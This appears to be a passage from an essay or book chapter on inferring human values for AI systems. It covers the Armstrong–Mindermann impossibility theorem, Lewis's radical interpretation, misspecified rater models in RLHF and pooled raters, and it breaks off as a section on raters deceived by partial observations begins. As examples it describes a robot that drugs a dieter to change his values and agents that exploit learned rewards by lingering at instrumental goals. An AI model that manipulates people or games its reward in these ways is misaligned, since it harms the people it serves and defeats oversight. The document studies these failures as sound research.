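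Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits and each of these conversions adds at most 200. Then every compatible pair has at least 999,800 bits, because running the planner of a shorter pair would give a program for the policy with fewer than a million bits. The degenerate pairs have at most 1,000,200 bits, so they are within 400 bits of the minimum.

The formal version depends on six basic operations:

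- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy;
- turn a policy into the planner p_π, which ignores rewards;
- turn a policy into the reward function R_π;
- combine a planner with a reward of zero;
- combine a reward function with the greedy planner;
- reverse the signs of both planner and reward function.

Chaining these operations gives four recipes. Three turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). A programming language is *c-reasonable* if no recipe adds more than c bits to the length of a pair.

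In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with the policy. This follows from applying the recipe to the shortest compatible pair.

In a c-reasonable language, the lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits, because reversing the signs in either pair produces the other and adds at most c bits.

The second proposition holds however complicated the true pair is. A man who wants to be healthy and a man who wants to be ill, each with a planner that leads to the same behaviour, have descriptions of nearly the same length. Since all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, observing more of it will not change the odds that the prior gave them.

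Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise R_π, because the planner must run the policy ten times to compare ten actions. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that avoids this by recognising when a reward function is made from a policy and running the policy only once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the habit explanation, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy explanation. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it should still allow mixtures, such as a man who acts from habit on weekdays and rationally at weekends.

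### How much of the simplicity result is proved

The propositions show that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that the sensible explanation is any longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer, though their argument is mostly qualitative. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that anyone who could define this formally would probably have solved the whole problem.

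Armstrong and Mindermann argue first that human biases are detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the reasonable pair of planner and reward long, but it makes the policy long too, since the policy already includes what the person would pay for each item. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the important question is whether the reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks.

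They answer that it contains the judgements of whoever drew the line between values and mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle of choice under risk, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects what people report about their own values. If the line between values and mistakes depends on such things, describing a particular line takes extra bits. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for drawing it without success, which Armstrong and Mindermann count as evidence, but not proof, that no such rule exists.

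The conjecture could be false. "He values his health but grabs food within reach" compactly summarises what the dieter does at thousands of shops and parties. The shortest program for a person's policy might similarly store values and a planner and compute the behaviour from them. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but because the two propositions would still hold, it couldn't be more than c bits shorter.

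How reassuring that is depends on c, because small differences in length make large differences in probability. With a prior that halves the weight for every bit, a 20-bit difference means odds of about a million to one. If the conjecture failed and the sensible explanation happened to be 20 bits shorter than its rivals, the prior would strongly favour it, and the propositions would still be true. The propositions don't determine which explanation is shortest. Programmers can write "maximise reward" and "minimise cost" about equally easily, so the answer would probably depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the dieter.

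Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that description lengths depend on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. Lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They reply that ordinary languages can express all six operations briefly. This seems right, but someone who builds the correct answer into the language is still making an assumption about the person, and the assumption is harder to notice.

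One of the paper's three reviewers also worried about the constant, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper. The reviewers read an earlier draft, which treated the complexity of the reasonable pair as a formal assumption. This reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified and asked for an upper limit on the constant, but thought the central claim was probably true. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. The same reviewer saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, which Everitt and colleagues had already proved for corrupted rewards, and considered the failure of simplicity the paper's real contribution. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without testing any humans. That is a fair complaint about the conjecture, but the two propositions don't need human data.

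### Reading other people anyway

The theorem seems to conflict with everyday life, where people regularly infer each other's values from behaviour. The dieter's friends would agree that he wishes he ate less cake, and so would he. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well, so people must be using something besides observation and a preference for simplicity. They call what people add *normative assumptions*, which are shared beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. For example, people might assume that someone who asks others to remove a temptation is making a mistake if he gives in to it.

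An appendix to their paper illustrates the idea with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice's call is rational under either one, given the matching belief about Bob's cards.

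Suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call in this hand, but the first looks like the code of someone who wants to win and the second like the code of someone who wants to lose. The theorem doesn't rule out this inference, because it applies to observers who know only the policy. But the inference assumes that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and neurons have no such labels.

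If Alice is human, we would normally watch her for longer, for example to see how she bets after glimpsing Bob's cards. In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong answers that this works only because we already assume she is like other people. There could be an Alice who wants Bob but acts exactly as a money-lover would in every situation. We ignore this possibility because no human is like that. Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests that researchers could extract the assumptions people already use instead of deriving the right ones from first principles.

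A commenter on the post objected that the assumptions in someone's head are just as unidentifiable as the values. Armstrong agreed that extracting them is no easier, but argued that we could extract both by looking inside the brain for the models people form of situations and the labels of better and worse they attach within them. The commenter replied that this takes further assumptions. If I imagine what you want, my brain contains your labels as well as mine, and someone has to decide which of them express my values. The commenter also doubted that neuroscience could do this within ten years, but thought it the most promising approach to value learning so far. Looking inside the brain gets around the theorem, but it replaces an assumption about planners with assumptions about what parts of the brain mean.

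One reader challenged the simplicity result directly in the comments on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, another of Armstrong's posts. The reader accepted that (p, R) and (−p, −R) are equally simple as descriptions, but doubted that this carries over to physical creatures, since a brain that competently seeks good experiences might be a simpler object than one that seeks bad experiences and reliably fails. Armstrong responded that a preference is an interpretation we place on a creature, so the two descriptions don't differ about anything in the brain itself. They didn't resolve the disagreement. If pleasant and unpleasant experiences differ in some way that a scientist could detect, the signs would no longer be interchangeable, but that difference would be evidence from outside the policy, like Alice's code.

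The post is about engineers trying to reduce clickbait on a site such as Facebook. They collect examples, train a network to recognise more, correct its mistakes and audit the results. The same procedure would work for pictures of dogs, but clickbait is roughly whatever people click on without really wanting to see it, so each label contains a judgement about where users' behaviour departs from their preferences. Armstrong thinks engineers can usually rely on their own judgement, because people's assumptions about each other are so similar. But engineers who mistake these assumptions for objective facts may not notice when their users would judge differently, or when the labels stop making sense for new kinds of content.

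A machine that acts on its conclusions can also change the person it is learning from. Another appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how uncertainty about the planner can make this look worthwhile. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that the dieter always values his health, and thinks there is a 1% chance that he values whatever he currently pursues. If the robot leaves him alone, his return is 10. If it drugs him so that he only ever wants to sit still, his return is 100 by his new standard, but his return from health falls to 9.5. The robot's expected return from drugging him is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4, so it drugs him. Small doubts about his real values are enough to make the robot do this if the alternative values are very easy to satisfy.

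The appendix classifies this as *overriding* the person's reward function, which happens when a machine puts someone in a situation where their own behaviour serves their values badly. The definition must start from a compatible pair, so the robot can't use it to find out which values are real. The definition also counts failing to make someone perfectly rational as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that they have no formal account of self-determination.

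### Karl, and the principle of charity

Philosophers worked on a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. He asks how the physical facts determine the rest. He answers that common sense contains a rough theory of persons, and that an interpretation of Karl is correct if it fits the principles of that theory well enough.

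Two of Lewis's six principles matter most here. Under the *Rationalization Principle*, we should give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Under the *Principle of Charity*, we should represent him as believing and desiring what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and desire in his place. Lewis allows for differences in evidence and upbringing, so Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

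Rationalization alone would allow us to interpret the dieter as a man who likes eating cake at parties and likes leaving it in shops. Charity counts against that interpretation, and more heavily against one in which he wants to be ill. The two principles conflict when the slice is on the table, because rationalization favours a desire for cake and charity favours a desire for health. Lewis expects cases like this, in which no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises do about equally well. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He thinks that what the person wants in such cases may be partly indeterminate, so there may be no exact answer to how much the dieter wants the cake.

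Lewis refuses to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he writes, it would show that we had not yet found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem proves this for a list with only one principle, that the planner and reward function must reproduce the policy. They agree with Lewis that the list needs to be longer, but they treat the additions as normative assumptions that the observer adds, whereas Lewis thinks the principles help to define what "belief" and "desire" mean. On his view, someone who describes the dieter as a lover of illness who keeps failing to get ill has probably misunderstood the word "love". Lewis also starts with more evidence, since his physical facts include everything inside Karl's head.

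Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we should interpret Karl's kind rather than Karl alone. He gives the example of a faulty mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17 of the normal machines, it means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. Likewise, if the dieter's brain is in a state that amounts to wanting health in most people, he wants health, whatever he does at parties. This fits Armstrong's view that we understand each other by assuming similarity. But interpreting the kind can't rule out an interpretation that reverses the signs for all of humanity at once, so we still need the principle of charity for that.

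Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis draws on, faced a similar problem with language. Why a speaker says a sentence depends on both what the speaker believes and what the sentence means. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter who starts without detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs must work out meanings and beliefs together. Davidson also relies on charity, which means looking for an interpretation that makes the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards.

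Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would narrow the choice of interpretations. If someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, mathematicians can prove that the person acts as if maximising expected utility, with definite degrees of belief and desire. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that these proofs don't narrow the choice enough. In the version of decision theory that both men used, preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility, up to a choice of scale. A product of 0.3 could come from a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 0.5, or from 0.4 and 0.75. Two interpretations can therefore fit all of a perfectly rational person's preferences and still differ on which of two events the person thinks more likely. Alice's poker hand is a simple example, since her call fits either a belief that she will win and a desire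 to win, or a belief that she will lose and a desire to lose.

Other versions of the theory do determine the probabilities, but one requires preferences between impossible acts, such as an act that has the same consequence whether or not a meteorite kills everyone. Others require preferences that no choice could reveal, or information about the person's beliefs. The paper also points out that a charitable interpretation depends on the interpreter, so three interpreters with different desires and evidence would read the same person in three different ways, much as engineers and users may disagree about clickbait. Elliott defends Lewis's theory in *Radical Misinterpretation* and blames many common objections on misunderstandings of how it is supposed to work. The argument about probabilities still counts against any attempt to get beliefs and desires from preferences alone.

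Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because "He wants to be healthy" is a claim about the man that can be true even if nobody ought to do anything about it. Lewis would say that the physical facts settle whether it is true, as far as anything does. Hume's point applies more directly to the planner. Calling the slice of cake a mistake means that the man should have refused it, given what he values, and that doesn't follow from a record of everything he has ever eaten.

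## Assuming a model of how raters choose, and being wrong about it

Behaviour alone can't reveal how a person turns values into choices, so anyone who learns values from ratings has to assume a rater model. The assumption buys a great deal. With the Bradley–Terry formula and a known β, unlimited comparisons of whole journeys fixed every return up to one constant. But suppose raters also have a soft spot b(x) for some journeys, perhaps because the porter whistles on the way. With β = 1, they prefer x to y with probability

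σ(G(x) + b(x) − G(y) − b(y)).

A program that assumes they choose by G alone will fit these choices perfectly, and the return it learns will be G + b. More raters would make the estimate of G + b more precise without bringing it closer to G. Testing the program on new comparisons from the same raters won't reveal the error, because it predicts those perfectly too.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the general problem in one equation. Let f be the assumed rater model and g the way the person really turns a reward function into data. If the true reward function is R, the program sees g(R) and settles on some R̂ for which

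f(R̂) = g(R).

If f and g are the same, R̂ differs from R only by the ambiguities described in the earlier sections. Otherwise, R̂ is also distorted by the difference between f and g.

### What a rater sees in a clip

Christiano and colleagues used a formula that scores a short clip by adding up its rewards. But someone who watches a few moves of a chess game will probably look at the position they lead to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore propose, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the clip falls short of the best possible play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prefer the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the reward the rater expects after the clip ends to the rewards in the clip.

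| Rater model | Score of a clip from state s₀ to state s_T |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σr |
| Regret (lower is better) | V*(s₀) − (Σr + V*(s_T)) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σr + V(s_T) |

Σr is the total reward within the clip, V*(s) is the best return obtainable from state s, and V(s) is the return the rater expects from s, which may be wrong. In each model, the rater chooses between clips Boltzmann-rationally, based on their scores. The regret formula in the table applies to actions with deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected return with that of the best available action, so the best action has no regret even if its result is unlucky.

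Suppose a corridor leads to the ward. Each step along it is worth −1, except the step that delivers the samples, which is worth +10. Later rewards count in full, so the best return from k steps away is 11 − k. A rater with correct beliefs about the building watches three clips of two steps each.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 steps away to 1 | −2 | 8 − (−2 + 10) = 0 | −2 + 10 = 8 |
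| From 3 steps away to 5 | −2 | 8 − (−2 + 6) = 4 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| From 5 steps away to 3 | −2 | 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

Summed reward predicts that the rater will be indifferent between all three clips, even though the porter walks the wrong way in one of them. Regret and bootstrapped return both predict that a rater will choose walking towards the ward over walking away from it 98% of the time, if both clips start three steps away. Their predictions differ for the two clips in which he walks towards the ward. Regret predicts indifference because he chose well in both, while bootstrapped return predicts that the rater will choose the clip that ends closer to the ward 88% of the time.

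Clips usually have the same length, so under the summed-reward model, choices between them can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Choices between whole journeys would have revealed it. Adding 2 to the reward of every step adds 4 to each of these clips and changes no choice, but it makes an ordinary step worth +1, so the porter does best to walk up and down forever without delivering anything. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in tasks that can end early unless they patched this problem. They suspect it is one reason researchers so often force every task to last a fixed time.

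### Regret, in theory and on Mechanical Turk

Knox and colleagues prove that regret doesn't have this weakness.

*Suppose a rater prefers the clip with less regret more than half the time, and picks either clip equally often when the regrets are equal. Then unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length determine which policies are optimal.*

The proof relies on the fact that no clip has negative regret, and that a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. The clips that no other clip beats therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that fits the comparisons must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

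Here the rater's errors don't need any particular form, and a rater who never errs works just as well. Under summed reward, the rater had to make Boltzmann-like mistakes to reveal the size of the gaps. But the optimal policy can be recovered because the theorem assumes that the rater already recognises optimal actions. Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption will hold less well where people have less expertise, and those are the tasks where a machine's help would be most useful.

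The researchers tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects compared clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid, where the reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for most steps. Beforehand, they learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. The researchers excluded anyone who seemed to have misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

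The test measured how much probability each model gave to the subjects' answers, using the same logarithmic penalty that programs use for fitting. The average penalty was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss, which correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. So regret describes these subjects better than summed reward does, but still poorly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, the subjects tended to favour the clip that did more to improve the van's position.

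The regret model's advantage carried over to the learned behaviour, mostly when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With 180 or more, both models always produced one, and the regret model usually scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons purely to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, that model did worse than random driving.

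They also simulated 100 delivery tasks in which each model learned from artificial raters who followed it exactly. The regret model did better at every dataset size. This is evidence that raters who choose by regret would be more informative, but it doesn't show whether people choose that way.

### Raters with wrong expectations

Marklund and Van Roy object that regret mixes what a rater wants with what the rater believes. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks there is a shortcut to the ward five steps down the corridor. They expect a return of 10 from there instead of 6, so they give the clip in which the porter walks away a score of −2 + 10 = 8, the same as the clip in which he walks towards the ward. An observer who knows that no shortcut exists, and assumes that the rater knows it too, can explain this score only by a reward for being at the far end of the corridor.

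With bootstrapped return, the observer can fit the rater's expectations V alongside the reward r. The two can be distinguished because a reward counts whenever a clip passes through a place, while an expectation counts only where the clip ends. If the rater likes clips that finish at the far end but gives no extra credit to clips that go there and come back, an expectation rather than a reward explains the pattern.

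Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem makes this precise with two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences over complete, endless futures. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. If both hold, some pair (r, V) fits the rater's preferences between clips, and in any pair that fits, r expresses their preferences over complete futures. The imagined future can be quite wrong, but the effects of a clip must eventually wear off in it, so the theorem doesn't cover a rater who thinks that a single mistake ruins everything forever.

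Its data must also include comparisons between clips that start in different states. If both clips always start in the same state and outcomes are certain, we can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward and subtract Φ from every expectation. This changes both scores by −Φ(s₀), so the rater's choice stays the same and the data can't rule out potential shaping.

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Using about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the program recovered their shared reward function from either person's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot of comparisons for such a small grid, and both simulated raters followed the assumed formula exactly. The program needed even more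 comparisons when raters had stronger expectations. Showing raters only clips that end in the same place helped considerably, because their expectations then cancel out.

If nobody knows which model raters follow, bootstrapped return is the safest of the three to assume. If a rater actually judges by summed reward, the program can still recover the right rewards by setting V to zero everywhere. Assuming regret can go wrong even with such a simple rater. In Marklund and Van Roy's counterexample, an agent in a good state can stay there for a tiny negative reward, or move for zero reward to a bad state where every step has a reward of −1. The rater compares single steps, so they slightly favour the move. A program that assumes regret interprets this preference as a judgement about the best long-run action, and learns to leave the good state.

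### When the learned reward is really an expectation

Developers more often make the opposite mistake, fitting a model that assumes raters judge by summed reward when raters actually think ahead. As Marklund and Van Roy point out, Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that their learned reward functions seemed to anticipate future rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad this can get.

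Take two clips of one step each, both starting in state s₀, with one ending in state s and the other in s′. A rater who uses bootstrapped return compares r(s₀) + V(s) with r(s₀) + V(s′), so only V(s) − V(s′) affects the choice. The program thinks that the rater is comparing r̂(s₀) + r̂(s) with r̂(s₀) + r̂(s′), so it matches the choices by making

r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′).

If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, r̂ therefore equals V plus a constant when the data are unlimited. The program has learned how promising each state is and uses that as the reward for being there.

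This resembles potential shaping, but shaping later subtracts the credit it gives for partial progress, and r̂ doesn't. An agent can therefore collect the value of a promising state again on the next step by staying there.

Marklund and colleagues build a small example around this, with a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1 and a terminal goal worth M. An agent that tries to move from the common state to the instrumental goal succeeds with probability ε at each step and otherwise remains where it is. From the instrumental goal, it can move to the terminal goal in one step, and from there it always returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

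Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, then loses 1 and gains 20. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, and no policy does better. We find each state's value by subtracting this average from the reward at every step and comparing each starting point with the common state. Starting at the terminal goal is worth 20 − 0.186 ≈ 19.81 more than starting in the common state. Starting at the instrumental goal is worth −1 − 0.186 + 19.814 ≈ 18.63 more. Since r̂ equals these values up to a constant, we can take the learned rewards to be 0 for the common state, 18.63 for the instrumental goal and 19.81 for the terminal goal.

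| Policy | True average reward | Learned average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.186 | (18.63 + 19.81)/102 = 0.377 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 18.63 |

The learned reward favours staying at the instrumental goal by a factor of almost 50, although this is actually the worst policy available. The rater had no false beliefs and chose exactly according to the theory, and the program had unlimited data. Marklund and colleagues prove that with this kind of comparison the same thing happens for every ε between 0 and 1 once M is large enough. When ε = 0.01, M only needs to be about 1.01.

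The agent can also get stuck when the learned reward contains only a small share of V. Suppose the learned reward is (1 − β)r + βV, where β now stands for the degree of confusion. In the example with M = 20, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06. This threshold can be arbitrarily low if the terminal goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. This matters because clips longer than one step produce a mixture of reward and value rather than exactly r̂ = V.

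Both results about getting stuck concern this one example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for later. They expect agents to get stuck wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a promising but unrewarding state. They find something similar in older Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive hand-washing. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to hold off washing for a minute, so a reward function learned from their choices might reward that minute. An AI therapist that maximised it could keep prompting one-minute pauses without ever curing anyone.

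A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later steps in which to linger. As Liu and colleagues explain, many RLHF methods treat each prompt as an independent problem in which the model picks an answer and the episode ends. If raters judge an answer partly by its consequences, and predict those correctly, the highest-scoring answer is still the one they should want. The danger is greater when developers train a system over long conversations or many-step tasks and reward it at every step.

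### How much error the inference can take

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in a rater model are harmless when the data are demonstrations, which show a person's policy, rather than comparisons. They call a model robust to an error if the program still learns an acceptable reward function, whatever the true reward function is. The learned function can count as acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

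| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |

Even when the Boltzmann model is wrong about how someone chooses, it can still identify their best action if that is the one they choose most often. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 8 and 0, and a porter with an odd decision process takes them on 50, 26 and 24 days out of 100. A program that assumes β = 1 infers values of 0.73, 0.08 and 0, so it correctly ranks the first route highest. The program fails for the dieter, who eats the cake every time someone serves it. Eating it is the worse action for him, but the program infers that it is the better one because he does it most often.

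The errors in the inferred values for the three routes can still matter. Tossing a coin between the best and the worst route has a true value of 5 and an inferred value of 0.37. Always taking the middle route has a true value of 8 but an inferred value of only 0.08, so the program ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Getting only the top of the ranking right isn't enough for developers who train a language model with a penalty for drifting from the original model, because they stop short of the policy with the highest score, and where they stop depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

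Skalse and Abate also prove that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. The person in the earlier example can take 6 now or carry on for two steps and receive 10 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.5, carrying on is worth 5 to them, so with β = 1 they take the 6 73% of the time. An observer who assumes 0.9, and knows the other rewards, infers that the final reward is about 5.6. A robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 should carry on, for a return of 9, but with the inferred reward it takes the 6. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers tend to pick the discount factor rather arbitrarily. The standard models don't tolerate errors about where actions lead either.

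These results are all-or-nothing, so a reward function counts as a failure even if it leads to only slightly worse behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies. But in a later paper that measures the size of the errors, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

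Comparisons can show a similar sensitivity. If one option is better by 10 and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational rater picks the worse one about once in 22,000 times. If the rater also answers at random 1% of the time, they pick the worse option about once in 200 times, a change of half a percentage point. A program that doesn't allow for random answers then infers a gap of 5.3, about half the true gap.

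An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. An observer who doesn't know that the lift was out of order may conclude that the porter dislikes lifts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they can sometimes be catastrophic.

### Many raters, one reward function

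So far we have assumed one rater, or many who agree. RLHF usually pools the choices of people who want different things, and the dataset often doesn't record who they are or why they differ.

Suppose a chatbot can give a technical answer or a plain one. Six raters in ten are specialists, for whom the technical answer is better by 2. The rest can't follow it, and for them it is worse by 5. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the technical answer wins a share of

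0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.53

of the comparisons, and a single reward function puts it ahead by 0.12. Yet if we average the two groups' values, it is behind by 0.8. The strong dislike counts for little because a rater can't do more than reject an answer every time. Whether averaging is the right way to combine people's values is a normative question, and the program has answered it without anyone asking. If the dataset recorded who the specialists were, developers could fit a reward function for each group.

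Pooling can also make the ranking of two answers depend on a third. Suppose raters make no errors, and 55% of them rank three answers x, y, z while 45% rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to y. But when the program sees every pair equally often, its best fit makes each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so it ranks the answers by average win rate. Here x wins 55% of its comparisons and y wins 72.5%, because everyone prefers y to z. The program therefore ranks y first, but would have ranked x first if z had never been in the data. Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues connected it to preference learning in 2023 and called unrecorded differences of this kind "hidden context".

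Developers often discard the evidence that raters disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes standard reward modelling as reducing split votes to a majority label. Keeping the vote proportions helps, but the Bradley–Terry model can only express disagreement as a small gap between the two answers' rewards. It therefore can't distinguish two answers that every rater finds about equal from two that raters strongly disagree about.

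One remedy is to give each answer a mean reward r and a spread s, and to treat its reward as a draw from a bell curve. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part of σ. But the extra freedom brings extra ambiguity. Fang and colleagues show that adding a constant to every mean changes no probability, as before, and neither does multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number.

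That preserves the order of the means, but raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons alone don't rule out a different multiplier for each prompt. A spread of 3 on a medical question and 1 on a request for a poem may therefore not mean that raters disagree more about the medical answers.

Fang and colleagues resolve this by adding *anchor judgements*, which place single answers above or below two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that an answer clears each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

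s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, let "acceptable" start at 0 and "excellent" at 2. If 84% of judgements call an answer at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its mean is 1 and its spread is about 1. If the figures for a second answer are 60% and 40%, its mean is also 1 but its spread is almost 4. Raters comparing the two answers directly would split evenly, so their choices would not show the difference in spread.

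Using the anchors requires more assumptions. The thresholds have to mean the same thing for every prompt, and the rewards have to follow a bell curve, which describes two opposed camps poorly. In experiments on four datasets with divided raters, Fang and colleagues report that their method produced better reward models and better-trained chatbots than rival methods did. But they took the anchor labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, because existing datasets rarely include such labels from people. The reward scale then depends on another model's outputs, and that model may itself rest on wrong assumptions about how raters choose.

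### Learning the mistakes as well

The obvious way to reduce the harm from a wrong rater model is to find a better one. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains, but researchers have tried to reduce the errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) added human failings to their model by hand, such as false beliefs and a weakness for nearby temptations. A model like theirs could represent the dieter as weak-willed, but it only helps with failings that the modeller has thought of.

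Shah and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to plan as the person does, mistakes included. Learning the planner could give better reward functions than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planning method with a network lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained.

Learning a planner from data also requires outside information, since behaviour fits any reward function if the planner is free to vary. One source is tasks where the rewards are already known. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Knox and colleagues had told the subjects what everything was worth, so the subjects' choices could show how they judged clips. To use the result elsewhere, we have to assume that people judge in the same way when nobody has told them the rewards. That is plausible for another delivery game, but much less so for legal advice, where many raters couldn't recognise the best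 argument.

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about learning from comparisons, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that most of the difficulty in inferring people's goals comes from modelling their errors. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every situation. A machine could then copy the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it would need to know which actions were mistakes, and it couldn't learn this by predicting the person's actions more accurately.

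## When raters see only part of what happened

A rater who knows exactly what they want can still reward the wrong thing if they are mistaken about what happened. Someone who asks a software assistant to install a package usually sees only a few lines of output, so they can be wrong about what the assistant did. This differs from the mistake of the rater who expected a shortcut in the corridor, which was about what would happen later.

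Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training on such ratings produces. In their model, goodness is the true return G(s) of the whole course of events s. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability they give to s after seeing o. Approval is the return they expect under that belief:

(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

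The probabilities form a table, the *belief matrix* B, with one row for each observation and one column for each course of events. Multiplying B by the list of returns gives the list of approvals. Each row has to add up to one, but the beliefs don't have to be sensible.

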